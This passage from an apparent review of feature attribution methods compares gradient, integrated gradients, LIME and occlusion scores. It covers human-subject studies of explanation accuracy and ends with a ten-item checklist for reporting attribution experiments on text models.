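|---|---|---|
| Masking area | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Confidence error | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Average, 70% weight on masking | 0.74 | 0.59 |

LIME wins with equal weights, but gradient times input wins once masking has more than about 60% of the weight.

The winner also depends on the rescaling. If a score of 1 instead means a masking area or confidence error of zero, gradient times input wins only if masking has at least about 69% of the weight. At 65%, the two rescalings therefore give different winners from the same measurements.

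Reporting properties separately still leaves some choices of this kind. *LIME-LLM* (2026) measures human agreement on SST-2 in two ways. Its own method scores 0.681 to IG's 0.665 on the area under the ROC curve, which compares true and false positives. But IG usually does better than methods that rewrite the text, including LIME-LLM, on the area under the precision-recall curve. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) respond to this problem in *NObSP* by reporting several measures and stating the bias of each.

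### Whether the choice makes a difference to people

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how accurate an explanation has to be before it helps someone predict a model's output. Their 200 participants saw curves with a highlighted region and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The class depended on a peak or valley hidden among similar shapes, and the highlighting covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that peak or valley.

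After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants correctly predicted 69.0% of the test cases at 100% coverage, 62.5% at 85%, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The drop in accuracy between 100% and 70% coverage was statistically significant, but reducing coverage further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. A more faithful method may therefore bring users little benefit if its explanations are still poor.

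Even with perfect highlighting, only 14 of 51 participants could name the pattern that determined the class. The experiment used artificial explanations whose only errors were sideways shifts, so its thresholds may not apply to real methods, which can scatter scores across the input.

The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people used attribution methods to work out how image classifiers made decisions. When a classifier relied on the background, occlusion and Grad-CAM were the most useful methods and the plain gradient was the least useful. The plain gradient was the most useful for a classifier that recognised leaves from fine details. The thesis suggests that gradient maps look noisy when the evidence is spread over a large area.

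This supports choosing a method for a particular task, but neither experiment used text or asked participants to correct a model. Baer and colleagues also describe an ImageNet study by Kares and colleagues, in which the best of three methods depended on whether they were compared by participants' ratings, participants' task performance or automatic measures.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for human participants can make predictions without using the explanations, so a high prediction score doesn't show that the explanations helped.

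### The reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any study using attribution should report, but they say the list is not an agreed standard. The last column shows how the items apply to gradients, IG and occlusion on text.

| Item | What to report | For this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | model and output | training data; logit or probability; predicted or gold class |
| R2 | features and display | tokens, words or spans; signed or absolute scores; sum or L2 norm |
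| R3 | reference | zero, padding, mask or average embedding |
| R4 | meaning of absence | deletion or replacement of an occluded token |
| R5 | path or sampling | straight or bent IG path; number of steps |
| R6 | axioms | completeness holds for IG but generally not for gradients or occlusion |
| R7 | approximation and randomness | IG's completeness error; seeds for sampling methods |
| R8 | sanity checks | whether scores change after randomising the weights or training labels |
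| R9 | faithfulness and stability | at least one measure of each |
| R10 | known failure modes | saturation for gradients, reference dependence for IG, unfamiliar inputs for occlusion |

R1 to R5 matter most for choosing between these methods, because a difference in any of them can look like a difference between methods. For R8, Sarpong and Commey list published evidence that the plain gradient, gradient times input and IG pass both randomisation checks and that Guided Backpropagation fails them. Their table has no entry for occlusion, so anyone including occlusion in a comparison should run the checks.

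A comparison also needs the random ranking's score, the number of tokens masked for each method, the amount of tuning and the variation between trained models, none of which the checklist explicitly requires. In one of their own examples, Sarpong and Commey report an insertion score of 0.74 for IG on an image classifier but no score for a random ranking, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good.
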